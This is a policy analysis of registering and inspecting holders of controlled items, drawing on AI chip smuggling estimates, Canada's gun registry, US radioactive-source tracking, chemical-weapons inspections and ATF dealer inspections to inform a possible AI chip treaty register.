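### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China have grown quickly. In 2023, CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter the country that year. For 2024, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all AI computing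 capacity in China.

Epoch AI estimated that figure in two ways. The first calculation starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and the press as having left legal channels, discounts them for false allegations and failed shipments, and then scales up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably sells. The central results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both have wide ranges and draw on some of the same cases. The two-list formula would not work here because Epoch AI cannot match individual chips between the two calculations.

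Undetected smuggling is the largest unknown. Epoch AI's central assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diverted capacity is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Before any discounts, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% were detected and 3 million if 10% were.

Two alleged cases, involving Supermicro servers and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of diversions. Small cases attract less attention, so little can be learned from the list about small holders. One dealer, though, told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer of that size would be well above the treaty's threshold.

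Public records have the same limits. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). That one seizure was worth about as much as all the shipments C4ADS found for 2023 to 2025. The sender had declared the servers as computer components, which would also hide them from anyone searching customs records for AI chips.

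Inspection visits don't necessarily reveal missing chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the American charges in the Supermicro case, which allege that the defendants used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who only counted server cases would have included any dummies.

A treaty that included China might reveal many of these chips. Epoch AI notes that reselling them is not illegal inside China, so companies that hide them from American investigators would have less reason to hide them from their own government. A register run by the United States and its allies would not have this advantage.

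### Canada's register of guns

The best-documented case of a government listing millions of items held by small owners is Canada's gun registry. Canada had long registered handguns and other restricted weapons, and the Firearms Act of 1995 added ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. The Act required every gun owner to have a licence by the start of 2001 and to register every gun by the start of 2003.

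The justice department told Parliament in 1995 that Canada's firearms programme would cost C$119 million and that fees would cover all but C$2 million. By 2001–02 the programme had spent about C$688 million and collected about C$59 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). Those figures left out some costs to other agencies. The Office's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) reports the government's figure of C$946 million for the net cost up to March 2005. That total covers licences as well as registration, and comes to roughly C$500 for each licensed owner.

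Much of the overrun came from paperwork. Planners expected errors or omissions in 20% of licence applications and 40% of registrations, but about 90% had them, and staff had to contact far more owners than planned. The forms asked for details that police wanted for investigations but that the registry didn't need to classify most guns. Contractors built the computer system while officials were still changing the rules. By 1999 the department had ordered more than 1,000 changes, and a small change to a form could take months and cost millions.

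Five provinces refused to run the programme, so the federal government had to run it for them, which added to the cost. A chip treaty would face a similar problem if some governments signed but left the work to others. The department concluded in 2001 that it had meant to focus on a few high-risk owners but had ended up regulating everyone.

Most owners eventually complied. In early 2003 the justice minister told Parliament, in a speech reproduced by openparliament.ca, that more than 1.9 million owners had licences and had registered more than 6 million guns. That was about three-quarters of the officially estimated 2.46 million owners and 7.9 million guns. But the estimates were unreliable. In 2000 the department believed the country had only 5.9 million guns, fewer than owners later registered.

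For restricted and prohibited weapons, officials could compare the new register with an older one, which listed about 1.2 million guns. By 2006, owners had re-registered only about half of them. Some owners may have ignored the rule, but a 1994 study had found that many of the old entries were outdated or wrong. An agency comparing chip declarations with old sales records would also have trouble telling undeclared chips from bad records.

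The new entries had errors too. To meet the deadline, officials had accepted incomplete forms, expecting to correct them when guns changed hands. By October 2004 they had verified only 27% of registered guns. Verifiers then checked almost 142,000 more as they changed hands, and had to correct the make on 12% of certificates and the serial number on 3%. At that rate, about 180,000 of the 6 million guns would have had the wrong serial number. Only 0.1% were in the wrong legal class, so the register was much more reliable for determining which kind of licence an owner needed than for identifying a particular gun.

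The gun registry also had trouble finding owners. The post office could not deliver 23% of the notices that cancelled a gun's registration. In one four-month period in 2005, officials cancelled the registration of 2,653 guns because the owners' licences had expired, and they did not know what had happened to 62% of those guns. The registry had no power to collect the guns, and the police did not have to tell it when they seized one.

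Canada's Conservative government, elected in 2006, promised to abolish the long-gun register, although its cost had already been cut sharply and registration capped at C$25 million a year. Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada's *The long-gun registry* (2006) cited the original cost overruns as part of the government's case. A bill to abolish the register failed in 2010. The Parliament of Canada's *Ending the Long-gun Registry Act* (2012) then ended registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns and ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec went to court to save the entries for its own residents and lost in 2015.

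The register's defenders cited the RCMP's *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010), in which the federal police assessed their own programme. According to the Red Deer Advocate, it concluded that the register helped officers prepare for urgent calls, such as domestic violence, and trace guns found at crime scenes. The evaluation also found widespread confusion about the programme. It is evidence that police used the list, but not that the list reduced shootings. The Auditor General did not examine the effect on shootings either.

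The defenders had a stronger argument about money. The evaluation estimated the running cost at C$1.1 million to C$3.6 million a year, according to Maclean's in *RCMP report*. That must be for the long-gun register alone, since the whole firearms programme had a budget of C$82.3 million in 2006. Most of the spending had gone on building the system, and closing it could not recover that money. A study commissioned by the RCMP, reported by Maclean's in *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million*, estimated that abolition would save at most about C$4 million a year. The Coalition for Gun Control (2013) later obtained government documents that put the saving at C$2 million, and said the RCMP would have to spend it on tracing guns and inspecting dealers without the register's records.

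## Keeping the register accurate as items change hands

Even a perfect initial register goes out of date as soon as a holder sells, scraps or loses an item. The agency has to learn of each change and check from time to time that holders still have what the records show. How hard this is depends partly on whether what is controlled is measured by quantity or counted as separate objects.

### Weighing and counting

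Nuclear plants hold much of their material in bulk, as powders, liquids and gases. Nobody can count a powder, so the plant draws up a balance for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 800 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 450 and measures 848 at the end. Two kilograms are unaccounted for, but the gap may be measurement error, because all four figures are measurements. If each measurement is typically off by 0.5%, and the errors are independent, the calculated loss is typically off by about 6.7 kilograms. A theft of eight kilograms, the IAEA's figure for a first bomb, would leave a gap only slightly larger than measurement error often produces. With measurements five times as precise, the typical error would be about 1.3 kilograms, and the same theft would be much easier to detect.

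Chips, guns and sealed capsules of radioactive material are separate objects, and each can carry a serial number. If the register lists 200 and an inspector finds 199, the agency can tell which one is missing.

Counting also takes less work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear material, estimates how long its forms take to complete. According to PRIA's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Tracking Your Radioactive Materials*, a summary of an NRC notice, seven respondents spend 308 hours a year on 77 inventory reports on nuclear material, or four hours per report. For serial-numbered radioactive sources, figures in the NRC's *Information Collection* (2026) work out to about seven minutes per report.

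AI chips can be counted, but a register has to keep up with what happens to them after the first sale. A technician may replace a faulty chip with one that has a different serial number, and the manufacturer may repair the old one and send it to another customer. Staff move chips between servers. Owners sell old equipment through dealers or scrap it, and a chip recorded as scrapped may be repaired and used elsewhere. If a cloud company with 10,000 chips replaced 3% of them a year, it would have to report 300 chips leaving and 300 arriving without gaining any computing capacity.

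The rules can reduce this work. If the register records a chip's site rather than its server, holders don't have to report moves within a building. Repairs are harder to exempt, because a holder could claim to have sent a missing chip back as faulty. The manufacturer would have to confirm that it arrived.

### Honest mistakes

Most discrepancies in a register will be mistakes. If 1% of holders make a mistake each year and one in 10,000 diverts chips, a regime with 100 holders would see one mistake a year and one diversion a century. A regime with 10,000 holders would see 100 mistakes and one diversion every year, and the agency would have to identify the diversion among them.

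The chance that any given discrepancy is a diversion is about 1% either way, but the work grows. An agency with one case a year can send someone to look into it for a month, while one with a hundred has to settle about two a week. One or two investigators could still manage that at three working days per case. If 20% of holders made mistakes, however, there would be 2,000 cases a year, or eight every working day, and the agency would probably start accepting explanations by letter, which a diverter could also provide.

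Keeping errors to 1% of holders is also harder than it sounds. In Canada's gun register, verifiers found the wrong serial number on 3% of the certificates they checked. If 3% of chip entries were wrong, more than 95% of companies with 100 chips would have at least one error in their lists. To reduce that share to 1%, only about one entry in 10,000 could be wrong. People typing numbers into forms will not be that accurate, so the numbers would have to come from software or a scanner.

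The agency can clear up some mistakes without a visit. A mistyped chip number usually creates two discrepancies, a chip that seems to be missing and an unknown chip with a nearly identical number, and a computer can pair them. If the seller and the buyer both report each sale, a forgotten report shows up as a sale that only one of them reported. The agency can then concentrate on missing chips that match no other record.

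A careful diverter will try not to leave such a gap. They could report the chips as scrapped, or sell them on paper to a company that soon closes, and the records would still match. The agency would have to check some transactions that look correct, and choosing which ones is a sampling problem.

### How the United States tracks radioactive sources

The closest precedent for a chip register with many holders is the National Source Tracking System, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs for sealed radioactive sources. Hospitals use these sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to inspect welds, measure the thickness of materials and survey oil wells. The main fear is that someone could use them in a "dirty bomb", which would spread radioactive material over a city.

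The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by how much they could harm someone who handled them without protection. A Category 1 source could kill or permanently injure a person within minutes to hours, and a Category 2 source within hours to days. A Category 3 source is unlikely to kill but could permanently injure someone who stayed close to it for longer. The tracking system covers Categories 1 and 2.

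Before the system existed, federal and state regulators knew who had a licence and how much each licensee was allowed to hold, but not what each one actually had. In November 2003 they asked roughly 2,600 licensees to report their holdings voluntarily, and more than half reported having Category 1 or 2 sources. The rule that created the system took effect in February 2007. It requires manufacturers to give every such source a unique serial number, and licensees to report when they make, send, receive, dismantle or dispose of one. Congress had allowed seven days for these reports, but officials thought that too long and set the deadline at the end of the next business day.

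Every January, each licensee compares its stock with the system's records. Sources leave the register through disposal, dismantling, export or decay. Decay has no equivalent for chips, because an old chip still works.

The rule set November 2007 deadlines for the first reports, but licensees did not begin reporting until January 2009. The NRC's *Summary of Background Information that Informed the Category 3 Re-Evaluation and Analysis*, written in about 2017, gives the system's size as more than 77,000 sources and about 1,400 licensees.

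The official estimate for 2026 is 977 reporting licensees, 17,825 reports and 2,181 hours of work a year, or about 18 reports and a little over two hours per licensee. The NRC's *Summary of Information Collection Request* (2005) had forecast only 2,587 reports and 412 hours, though it may have covered paper forms and not online entries. It also counts 7,500 to 10,000 transactions a month, which over a year is several times the 2026 number of reports. The two figures must measure different things, perhaps because one report can list many sources, so the average of seven minutes per report may not be the time it takes to track one source.

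Even so, the burden on each licensee is light, partly because the system leaves most of them out. NRC (2026) counts about 2,700 licences under its own authority, plus about 20,000 licensees under the 40 states that regulate most radioactive material themselves. Roughly one licensee in twenty reports to the tracking system. For the others, regulators have a register that shows what each is licensed to hold, but not what it actually has.

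### The attempt to add smaller sources

The NRC has considered tracking smaller sources since before the system opened. In 2006 its staff said they had too little data to estimate the cost, and the commissioners, who run the agency, ordered a one-time survey of holders. In April 2008 the NRC proposed tracking all sources down to a tenth of the Category 3 threshold, because the IAEA classes Category 3 sources as dangerous and because someone could collect enough of them to reach Category 2.

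Licensees began reporting Category 1 and 2 sources in January 2009. That month the NRC staff asked to wait a year to learn from the new system before going further, but the commissioners refused. In June the staff recommended a narrower rule that would extend reporting only to Category 3. The NRC's *No NSTS expansion at this time* records that the commissioners could not reach a decision, so they did not approve the rule. Some of them thought the NRC should first have studied how vulnerable the sources were.

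The number of holders was also uncertain. The cost analysis for the 2009 rule assumed 1,000 licensees with Category 3 sources, but by 2017 the estimate was 4,500. The later estimate was based on what licences authorised, so some licensees may have held less. Still, the first estimate could have been too low by a factor of four, even though these holders already had licences. People do not need a licence to own AI chips, so an agency would know less about the owners at the start.

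### Buying sources with a false licence

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the controls on radioactive material by setting up a fictitious company and obtaining a genuine licence. Its investigators altered the licence with commercially available software, then placed orders that together would have totalled a Category 3 quantity.

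The NRC tightened its checks on new applicants, and in 2015 GAO tried again with more preparation. It rented shop and warehouse space so that the company would look real when officials visited, and applied for licences from one NRC office and two states. Two of the three applications failed, but the third succeeded because a state reviewer did not follow the procedures. GAO used the licence to order one Category 3 source for surveying wells, then altered the licence and ordered a second. The two together would have been a Category 2 quantity, though GAO never took delivery of either.

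The trick worked because sellers of Category 3 sources are allowed to rely on a copy of the buyer's licence. For Categories 1 and 2, the seller has to check the licence with the regulator, usually through an online system. In 2016 GAO recommended requiring the same check for Category 3 and adding those sources to the tracking system.

A licence check would have exposed GAO's altered document, because the regulator's copy showed the true limit. It would not have stopped a buyer from using a genuine licence to place orders with two sellers, each within the limit but together above it, since neither the sellers nor the regulator would have known the buyer's total. Tracking would show the total, but reports are due by the end of the next business day, so both shipments could leave before the system recorded either one.

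The NRC's *Description of Options and Associated Pros/Cons* includes a version that closes this gap by having sellers report before shipping. The system would count a pending shipment against the buyer's limit, so it would flag the second order while the first was still on its way. Designers of a chip register would also have to choose between reporting before and after a sale. If holders reported sales afterwards, a buyer could cross the registration threshold with several orders on one day, and the agency would find out only after the chips had arrived.

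### What the extension would have cost

After GAO's report, the NRC's commissioners asked for a full study of Category 3 sources. The *Regulatory Impact Analysis of the Accrued Costs and Benefits of Options*, completed in 2017, covers the 4,500 licensees in Category 3 and 13,786 more with smaller amounts. The table gives its estimates for Category 3, in 2017 dollars. The totals include the costs to the NRC and the states.

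| Measure for Category 3 | Industry, once | Industry, per year | Everyone, once | Everyone, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check before every transfer | $904,500 | $63,124 | $5.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Licence check by manufacturers and distributors only | $2,625 | $35,235 | $4.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Yearly inventory report to the tracking system | $787,500 | $229,500 | $4.9 million | $0.6 million |
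| Tracking, with reports by the next business day | $3.4 million | $364,500 | $8.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Tracking, with reports before shipping | $3.4 million | $364,500 | $9.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Background checks at 1,550 licensees | $19.0 million | $9.9 million | $23.6 million | $10.0 million |

Adding Category 3 to the tracking system would therefore have cost industry almost four times as much at the start as licence checks, and almost six times as much each year. The sums for a single licensee are small, at $764 to begin, mostly for setting up an account and training someone to use it, and $81 a year after that. If owners of AI chips had the same costs, the start-up cost would be less than 0.2% of the $500,000 that sixteen H100s cost in 2025. But the $81 assumes very few transfers, and chip owners with regular repairs would have more to report.

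Governments would have paid most of the annual cost of licence checks, about $850,000 against industry's $63,000, because small holders rarely transfer anything. The study assumes that about 1,160 of the 4,500 licensees move sources four times a year and the other 3,340 once every three years. Licensees who need the online system so rarely may not bother to get an account, so the study assumes that half of all licensees would phone or email the regulator instead.

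That comes to about 2,900 manual checks a year. Each would cost the licensee $3.58 in staff time, and the help desk that processes the forms would cost the NRC $360,000 a year, or about $125 per check. A chip register would probably have many holders of this kind, such as a hospital that buys two servers and then nothing for three years. An agency that budgeted by the number of transactions would underestimate the work of answering these holders.

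Extending licence checks to all 18,286 licensees below Category 2 would have raised the total cost to $10.2 million at the start and $2.5 million a year. This would have quadrupled the number of licensees covered but less than doubled the start-up cost, because writing the rules costs about the same however many people must follow them.

### Putting the duty on sellers

Requiring only manufacturers and distributors to check licences would cost the least by far. There are about fifteen of them, they already use the online system for larger sources, and they are involved in about 80% of Category 3 transfers. Half of those transfers are sales to customers and half are returns of old sources. But sales between users would go unchecked.

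This approach would suit the first sale of AI chips, since a few designers and server makers supply nearly all of them. It would work less well for resales. Many radioactive sources become too weak to use, so the customer needs a replacement and often returns the old one to the company that sold it. A three-year-old AI chip still has resale value, and its owner can sell it to whoever pays most. A rule for chip sellers would also have to cover used-equipment dealers, who are more numerous and harder to find than the manufacturers.

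American rules for radioactive devices include a lighter form of registration that relies on reports from sellers. Some devices, such as factory gauges, are designed for people with little training in radiation safety. Anyone who buys one becomes a "general licensee" simply by having it. Manufacturers report their sales to the regulator each quarter, and owners of the riskier devices also register every year. The NRC does not routinely inspect these owners. It knew of only 13 under its own authority whose devices contained Category 3 sources, and it guessed that the states had between 85 and 170. A chip agency could use a similar scheme for owners just above the threshold, but with quarterly reports it could learn of a sale up to three months late.

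### The 1,550 who could collect a dangerous quantity

The study separately considers about 1,550 licensees that could hold enough Category 3 sources at once to add up to a Category 2 quantity. They include companies that lower sources into oil wells to survey the rock, and clinics that treat cancer with a source placed inside the body. Either may have several sources in the same place in the course of normal work, such as when crews return equipment to storage at the end of the day.

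A collection like that should trigger the stricter security rules for Category 2, and licensees often have procedures to keep their sources below that level. The concern was that a procedure might fail, or that an employee might take advantage while the sources were together. The proposed remedy was to vet everyone with unescorted access at all 1,550 licensees, an average of 12 people each. This would have cost each licensee about $12,300 at the start and $6,400 a year, even if it never brought its sources together. The NRC's staff thought the benefit too small to justify the cost.

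Chips can also be pooled, but distance matters less because those in several buildings can work together over a network. Radioactive sources have to be in the same place to become more dangerous, so an inspector can see whether a licensee has gathered them. An agency that copied the American approach and looked only at what is stored in one place would miss chips pooled across buildings.

### Why the staff said no

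In August 2017, NRC staff advised against both tracking and compulsory licence checks for Category 3 sources. The NRC's *Re-evaluation of Category 3 Source Security and Accountability* (2017) gives their reasons. Threat intelligence did not support more controls, and there was no recorded case of a licensee collecting Category 3 sources for a malicious purpose. Inspectors already visited about a fifth of licensees each year. The tracking system was also built as a register, not to control sales, so it would not stop anyone from buying too much.

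Most outside commenters agreed with the staff. Medical organisations feared extra paperwork and higher costs with no real gain in security. Some of the staff's recommendations differed from those of the joint working group of federal and state officials that had studied the question. The NRC did not publish the annex that explains why.

The absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Regulators do not keep a running total of each licensee's Category 3 sources, so a licensee that collected too many might go unnoticed. But licensees have to report stolen sources, and an attack would be hard to miss.

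Incident reports also mix thefts with ordinary mishaps. According to HS Today's *GAO Warns of Increasing Risk of a Dirty Bomb Attack*, the NRC reported more than 2,000 events involving nuclear materials from 2010 to 2019, including losses, thefts, leaks and excessive doses. That is about 200 a year, or a little under one for every hundred licensees. In 2019, a technician in Arizona stole three radioactive devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material in a shopping mall, but police arrested him first. He already worked with the devices, so a licence check on buyers would not have stopped him.

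GAO and the NRC disagree most over what counts as harm. The NRC bases its categories on radiation injuries, and by that measure a Category 3 source is a modest danger. GAO wants the NRC to count economic damage as well. In the 2024 Federal News Network interview *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is urged to improve its dirty bombs policy*, Allison Bawden, the GAO director responsible, mentioned chaotic evacuations and businesses losing the use of part of a city. GAO's example is a 2019 hospital accident in which a small quantity of material led to $150 million in costs for one building.

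Tracking with reports before shipping would have cost about $38 million over twenty years, without discounting. If it could prevent only an event that costs $150 million, it would have to cut the chance of one in that period by roughly 25 percentage points to pay for itself, which is implausible. GAO says that a dirty bomb could cost billions. At $2 billion, a cut of about two percentage points would be enough. The staff's conclusion is therefore reasonable if the loss would be $150 million, but doubtful if it would be $2 billion. A chip register would face a similar dispute, as there is even less agreement about how much damage a missing cluster could do.

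### Decisions since 2017

The commissioners accepted the advice not to track Category 3 sources but told the staff to develop other improvements. The NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2022), sent to the commissioners that December, would have made sellers check Category 3 licences with the regulator, a measure the staff had rejected five years earlier. It would also have added checks that applicants were genuine. Another GAO report that year had called for immediate licence checks and for licences that are harder to forge.

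Four commissioners voted. Crowell supported the rule and cited GAO's 2016 and 2022 reports in NRC voting papers. Caputo's vote sheet, in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, is marked both "approved" and "disapproved", as is Wright's in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024). In March 2024 the Commission announced, as it had in 2009, that it was "unable to reach a decision". The Federal Register (2024) then recorded the end of the project, which included the checks on applicants.

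GAO's recommendations on Category 3 stayed open. In its reply to GAO, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability*, the NRC "respectfully disagrees" with the call for more security measures and considers the present rules sufficient. It has reminded licensees to verify a buyer's licence before any transfer, but a copy of the licence is still enough for Category 3.

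Since then the NRC has moved towards fewer requirements. An executive order of May 2025 required it to revise all its regulations, and three proposals in 2026 affect holders of radioactive material. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would no longer require holders of Category 2 material to check every week that it is still there. The NRC reasons that workers use many of these devices daily and would notice if one disappeared. For a device that stays in storage, the holder would rely on alarms and occasional counts, but the proposal would also remove the separate requirement to maintain and test the alarms. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an organisation that follows nuclear regulation, lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

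In May the NRC proposed a new licence for some small holders, including users of portable gauges and certain medical and laboratory equipment. They would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the rules, rather than apply for an individual licence. The NRC expects the whole package of changes to save industry, the states and itself about $3 million. In October it proposed to raise the amounts that anyone may hold without a licence (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing*, 2026). Licensees in the 40 self-regulating states could not use that exemption until their state adopted it, so for a time the same source could need a licence in one state but not in another. None of the three proposals would add Category 3 sources to the tracking system.

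## Choosing which holders to inspect

An agency that oversees thousands of holders cannot visit them all every year. It can pick holders at random or pick those where it has some reason to expect problems, and most regimes do some of both.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a register lists N holders, d of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n holders at random. Any one violator escapes a visit with probability 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the agency is willing to accept a probability β of missing every violator, it can set the two equal and solve for n:

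n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The formula slightly overstates the number of visits needed, because each violator who escapes inspection leaves fewer unvisited places for the other violators. The table applies the formula to 5,000 holders, with β set at 5%.

| Violators among 5,000 holders | Share of holders | Visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 60 |
| 50 | 1% | 291 |
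| 10 | 0.2% | 1,295 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 3,882 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 4,750 |

Sixty visits are enough if one holder in twenty cheats. If only one holder cheats, inspectors have to visit nearly everybody.

When violations are common, the size of the register hardly affects how many visits the agency needs to be fairly confident of finding at least one. If 5% of holders are cheating, it needs 46 visits for a register of 100, 57 for 500, and 60 for either 5,000 or 50,000. So a small inspectorate can measure how well a very large group of holders follows the rules. If 60 random visits find no violations, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of holders are cheating. If 300 visits find faulty records at 60 sites, the true rate is probably between about 15% and 25%, and the agency can use that estimate to judge whether its forms are too difficult or its deadlines too short.

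The formula assumes that a visit always uncovers a violation. If inspectors notice only half of the violations at the sites they visit, they need about 120 visits instead of 60, and a single violator has a 50% chance of escaping even if they visit every site. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro smuggling case give reason to doubt that inspectors would catch every violation. The formula also covers only registered holders, so a holder that never registered has no chance of being selected.

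### Finding a rare violator

Repeating the draw every year raises the chance of catching a persistent cheat, but slowly. If inspectors visit a random 10% of holders each year, they have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of finding the cheat within five years, and reaching 95% would take 29 years. Inspectors of American radioactive-source licensees visit about a fifth of them a year, which would give about a two-in-three chance of finding such a cheat within five years.

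The agency could instead visit holders in rotation and reach every one within ten years. But a holder that had just been inspected would know it faced no inspection for the next nine years. Under a random draw, an inspection last year does not lower a holder's chance of being inspected this year.

Both calculations assume that a cheating holder stays in place. A front company that buys chips, keeps them for three months and closes would have only about a 2.5% chance of being inspected if 10% of holders were drawn each year. To catch it, an agency would have to react to the purchase.

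Knowing where to look improves the odds of finding a diverter far more than extra visits do. If there is one diverter among the estimated 33,000 small chip owners, 500 random visits a year have a 1.5% chance of finding it. Suppose the agency can use sales records and tips to pick out 1,000 suspicious owners, and that this group has a 60% chance of including the diverter. If 400 of the 500 visits go to the suspicious group, the chance of finding the diverter rises to about 24%. Matching that with random visits would take nearly 8,000 of them.

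Random visits are still useful in such a scheme because even holders that look innocent risk being inspected. How much they deter depends on the penalty. A dealer who could make $1 million by diverting chips, with a 10% chance of discovery, would gain on average unless discovery meant losing that profit and paying a penalty of at least $9 million.

### How chemical inspectors choose plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty banning those weapons, has the most carefully documented method for choosing which sites to inspect. The treaty lists chemicals of concern in three schedules. It also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary carbon-based chemicals but might be able to make weapons material. There are many of these plants, and most do only legitimate work.

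In 2025 the OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at these other facilities (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Its member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs and worsening security might prevent the agency from completing the 2026 plan.

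OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) doesn't give a total for the declared plants, but its breakdown by country implies that roughly 1,800 to 5,300 of them had never been inspected. At 130 visits a year, inspectors would need about 14 to 41 years to reach all of these plants, even with no repeat visits. If plants were chosen purely at random, each would have at most a 7% chance of a visit in any year.

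The draw is not purely random. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out how it works. Each plant site gets a relevance score, based on:

- how many plants on the site make the chemicals in question;
- how much they produce, with the highest weight for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year;
- whether any plant makes compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve and mustard agents, which raises that weight from 1 to 7;
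- what kind of product the site makes;
- how long ago inspectors last came, if they have visited within ten years.

The agency then sorts each country's unvisited sites into three equal groups by score and combines the groups across countries. After setting aside some visits for repeat inspections, it draws 85% of the remaining visits from the top group, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. Including some lower-scoring sites maintains the deterrent. Within each group, geography and relevance count equally in the selection.

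Choosing sites by geography conflicts with choosing them by relevance. The geographical half of the calculation gives a country one point plus half the square root of its number of sites in the group. A country with 100 sites gets six points and a country with four gets two, so on this half alone each site in the second country is more than eight times as likely to be selected. The treaty also caps combined annual visits to a country's other facilities and its plants handling the least restricted scheduled chemicals at three plus 5% of such sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country reaches the limit of 20 once it has 340 sites. The country with the most unvisited sites seems to have had about 1,000 in 2022, so visiting them all at 20 a year would take about 50 years.

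The weighting helped only moderately. High-scoring sites made up 22% of those open to inspection in 2022 and got 40% of the planned visits, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be visited as a lower-scoring site. In 2011 the agency had expected high-scoring sites to get 54% of visits. Nearly all the targeting came from the division into three groups. Within the top group, low-scoring sites were 14% of the total but got 25% of the visits, even though a relevance score is meant to direct visits to high-scoring sites.

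Even a perfect score would measure only what a plant could do, not what it is doing. An agency that ranked chip holders by how many chips they have and how fast those chips are connected would have the same problem. It would sensibly send inspectors to the holders most able to carry out a large training run, but a reseller quietly moving small lots abroad would rank near the bottom.

Selection also depends on countries filing their declarations on time. For 2024, 21 of the 90 countries with something to declare filed late, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait's declaration arrived on 30 March 2026, 364 days late. A late declaration can leave a country's sites out of the draw, or put them in with old information. A government could therefore file late to protect a plant from inspection for a year.

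### Acting on a tip

Under the treaty, any member country that suspects an undeclared site in another can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection", which only a three-quarters vote of the agency's Executive Council can stop. No country had asked for one by October 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). By then the agency had made 4,891 routine industry inspections. A government that demands a challenge inspection has to accuse another in public, and probably has to reveal something about how it got its information.

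Syria is the clearest case of a false declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. Inspectors verified the destruction of everything on the list but could never confirm that the list was complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look for the rest. More than 100 locations may have been involved, and inspectors visited 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026. Their leads came from documents and interviews with people who had worked on the programme, since sampling the declared sites could not have turned up undeclared ones.

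One of those leads also shows why speed matters. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, although the OPCW had asked the authorities to leave them in place. Servers are easier to move than gas cylinders, so a chip agency with a good tip would probably have only days to act on it.

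### How American officials inspect gun dealers

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses gun dealers in the United States, has many more licensees than the chemical inspectors have plants. ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025 lists 127,739 licensees, down slightly from 128,690 a year earlier. Nearly 50,000 of the 2025 licences belonged to collectors, and most of the rest belonged to dealers, pawnbrokers and manufacturers.

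ATF made 8,472 compliance inspections that year, equal to 6.6% of all licensees. If none of the visits went to collectors, inspectors reached 10.9% of the other licensees, close to the 10% in the earlier example. The fact sheet gives no inspection target. Inspecting every licensee other than collectors once every three years would take about 26,000 inspections a year, three times as many as ATF made. A five-year cycle would take about 15,600 a year.

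ATF inspects a much larger share of licensees where there are fewer of them. It also licenses 8,955 makers, sellers and users of explosives, and it made 3,304 compliance inspections of them, or 37%. A gun dealer is therefore less than a third as likely to be inspected in a given year as a holder of an explosives license or permit.

Fewer than half of ATF's visits to the gun trade are compliance inspections. Inspectors also made 8,562 visits to licence applicants, 1,757 to businesses that were moving and 495 after a theft or loss. An event prompts each of these visits, so inspectors don't have to choose whom to see. ATF refused only 14 applications, but applicants withdrew or abandoned 2,201, about a quarter, though some may have done so for other reasons. Even so, a visit before licensing is probably an inexpensive way to deter people who could not pass one, and a chip agency could also visit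 holders when they first cross the threshold.

The compliance inspections had these results.

| Result recommended | Inspections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 4,604 | 54% |
| Report of violations | 1,553 | 18% |
| Licence surrendered or business closed | 881 | 10% |
| Warning letter | 677 | 8% |
| Warning conference | 547 | 6% |
| Other | 127 | 1% |
| Revocation | 83 | 1% |

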